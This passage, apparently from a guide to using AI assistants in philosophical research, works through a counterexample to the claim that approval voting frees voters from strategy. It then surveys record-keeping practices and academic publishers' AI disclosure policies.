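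If A and B are tied before Alice votes and C is out of reach, ticking only A elects A, while ticking both A and B leaves the tie in place. If B and C are tied and A is out of reach, ticking both A and B elects B, while ticking only A leaves the tie in place. With ties broken at random, Alice does better by ticking only A in 5 of the 19 situations and by ticking both in 4. Her choice makes no difference in the other 10. The situations aren't equally likely, so these counts aren't probabilities, but they show that her best ballot depends on how others vote.

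The philosopher can also check whether a dishonest ballot ever pays. The earlier theorem about honest ballots rules this out for three candidates. With four, Endriss found a possible exception in only one of 65 situations. Suppose the voter prefers A to B to C to D. B and D have 10 votes each, and A and C have 9 each. The voter's undominated options are:

- tick A, for a tie between A, B and D,
- tick A and B, which elects B,
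- tick A and C, which is dishonest, for a tie between all four.

Let *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* be the values the voter places on the candidates. If ties are broken at random, the dishonest ballot is best only if

(*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*)/4 > (*a* + *b* + *d*)/3, which means 3*c* > *a* + *b* + *d*, and

(*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*)/4 > *b*, which means *a* + *c* + *d* > 3*b*.

Adding the two right-hand inequalities gives *c* > *b*, but the voter prefers B to C, so the dishonest ballot can't be best. Endriss proves the same for any number of candidates, as long as ties are broken at random and the voter knows how everyone else voted.

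Real voters don't know how the others will vote. Suppose there is only one other voter, who is equally likely to tick A and B or C and D. Someone who values A, B, C and D at 10, 9, 8 and 0 does best to tick A and C, which elects A in the first case and C in the second. This ballot is dishonest because it includes C but leaves out B, which the voter prefers to C. An assistant that summarised the theorem without the condition that voters know the other votes would mislead the philosopher.

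The critique's claim that such situations are commonplace is harder to check. Center for Election Science's *Bullet Voting* compares how often voters mark only one candidate under different systems. In one ranked-choice election, voters ranked only one candidate on about 52% of 143,359 ballots. Ranking a second choice can't hurt the first under that system, so these voters had no strategic reason to stop at one. Marking only one candidate under approval voting is therefore also weak evidence of strategy. Researchers would need to know voters' preferences as well as their ballots to settle how common such situations are. The philosopher can leave that question open, because one realistic case is enough to refute the claim that approval voting frees voters from strategy.

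### Revising the view and showing it to someone

Before giving up the claim, the philosopher should see whether another definition of honesty would save it. A different article titled *Approval Voting* defines sincere voting as ticking every candidate who is better than average. If Alice values the candidates at 10, 9 and 0, the average is 6.3, so her only honest ballot ticks A and B. This definition doesn't free her from strategy either. She no longer has to choose between honest ballots, but she can now gain by voting dishonestly, since ticking only A may stop B from winning.

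The revised view is: "With three candidates, nobody gains by ticking one candidate and leaving out another they prefer. But voters may still have to guess who is in front, so approval voting doesn't free them from strategic voting." The philosopher records how their confidence in the original claim changed:

| After | Confidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Writing down the view | 70% | Voters can tick a second candidate |
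| Reading Brams and Fishburn | 35% | Strategyproof only for voters with two groups |
| Objection and replies | 10% | Alice's best ballot depends on others' votes |
| Checking and redefining honesty | 3% | The case holds up on both definitions |

In this example, half of the change came from opening a paper. If several such records showed the same pattern, the philosopher should spend more time reading and less time generating objections.

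The human critic should get the revised argument but not the chat or the philosopher's ratings. It helps if the critic first restates the claim, in case they and the philosopher read it differently, as Cooper and colleagues' raters often did. The critic then rates the best objection they can find, and the two discuss any differences. The critic should work without an assistant, because a similar model might repeat the same mistakes. The critic may also raise something neither the philosopher nor the assistant thought to ask, such as why it matters whether voters are strategic.

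### When to skip steps

All nine steps take about six hours, which is too long for a minor question or one the philosopher can easily revisit. If they have only an hour, they should write down their view, ask the assistant for objections in neutral wording, work through the best one by hand and open the source their argument most depends on. If the answer can be fully checked, they can go straight to checking it.

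If an objection rests on a case that is quick to work through, the philosopher can skip the second session and the ratings. Alice's case takes about five minutes and is enough to refute the original claim. The philosopher spends the remaining hours mainly on developing a more precise view to replace it and learning where the objection came from. That is worth the time for an article, but probably not for a club that only wants to choose a voting method.

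### Records and disclosure

For each session, the philosopher should save the date, the model and version, whether memory was on, the prompts and answers, and what ended up in the text. They should also note which sources they opened and which they know only from a summary. Cooper and colleagues always kept their original ratings when they revised them, a good practice for confidence figures too. The advice to keep a log rests on reasoning alone, but a log makes disclosure much easier.

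The journal *Ethics* published its rules on AI in December 2025. According to Daily Nous' *Ethics Announces AI Policy*, AI can't be an author because it can't take responsibility. Authors take full moral and legal responsibility for their claims, their arguments, and the sources they cite or fail to cite. They must disclose any tools that generated content in the submission and how they used them. Presenting an AI's objections as one's own counts as plagiarism.

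Citing the tool may not be enough either, because the objection may come from a human author in the training data. Under the policy, authors may need to find and cite the original source. If they can't identify one, they should add a note that they first learned of the objection through the tool, with the tool's name and the date. One commenter doubted that a chatbot can report accurately where its ideas come from, so authors should search the literature instead of relying on its answer. In the approval-voting article, the philosopher should cite Niemi for the objection and could add an acknowledgement such as "An AI assistant suggested this objection and a second one proposed replies. I checked the sources and calculations myself."

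The journal's editor, Douglas Portmore, clarified some cases in the comments. He sees nothing wrong with asking an AI for the ten most important papers on a topic and summaries of them. He says authors should disclose that an AI wrote the code for a diagram. He doesn't think it's dishonest to have ChatGPT help edit one's own sentences, even without acknowledgement, though he had earlier recommended acknowledging such editing in Daily Nous' *Editor of Ethics Floats AI-Use Guidelines*. Brian Weatherson, who edits another journal, suggests asking how people would feel if a thesis adviser had done the same work. He thinks that human editors, too, have long received too little credit from authors.

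The rules are stricter for reviewers, who must not base their assessment even partly on an AI's summary, use AI to generate any part of the report, or upload a submission to a service that might not keep it confidential.

Other publishers draw the line elsewhere:

- University of Chicago Press' *AI Guidelines* prohibit authors of its books from using AI to write or rewrite text or to generate arguments.
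- University of Illinois Press' *AI Policy* requires authors to tell their editors about any use of generative AI, including for editing and bibliographies.
- Anatolian Journal of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* allows AI only for checking grammar, spelling and consistency of style.
- Open Library of Humanities' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2025) doesn't insist on a public AI statement with every article.

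Chicago also publishes *Ethics*, but lets its journals set their own rules. An objection suggested by an assistant could therefore appear in an *Ethics* article with proper credit, but probably not in a Chicago book.

*Ethics* can't detect undisclosed AI use, though its editors may ban people who break the rules. Portmore compares such use to plagiarising a student's ideas, which journals can't detect either. Under the policy, ideas that don't originate with the author may also make a submission less publishable, which gives authors a reason not to disclose AI use. Leiter Reports' *A Public Choice Analysis of the New AI Policy* (2026) calls the policy basically an honour system and warns that disclosure rules may favour famous authors. Readers who distrust AI may assume that a well-known philosopher wouldn't use it but suspect an unknown one.

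The profession may yet agree on common rules. Weinberg reports that the Marc Sanders Foundation is bringing together editors from *Ethics*, *Mind*, the *Philosophical Review* and other journals and presses at New York University in April 2027 to work towards a coordinated response. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran doubts that a single response is possible or desirable for such a diverse community, and would prefer smaller groups to coordinate on a variety of approaches. For now, authors should read their intended journal's rules before they start, because some rules prohibit steps in this procedure and an author can't undo them at submission.
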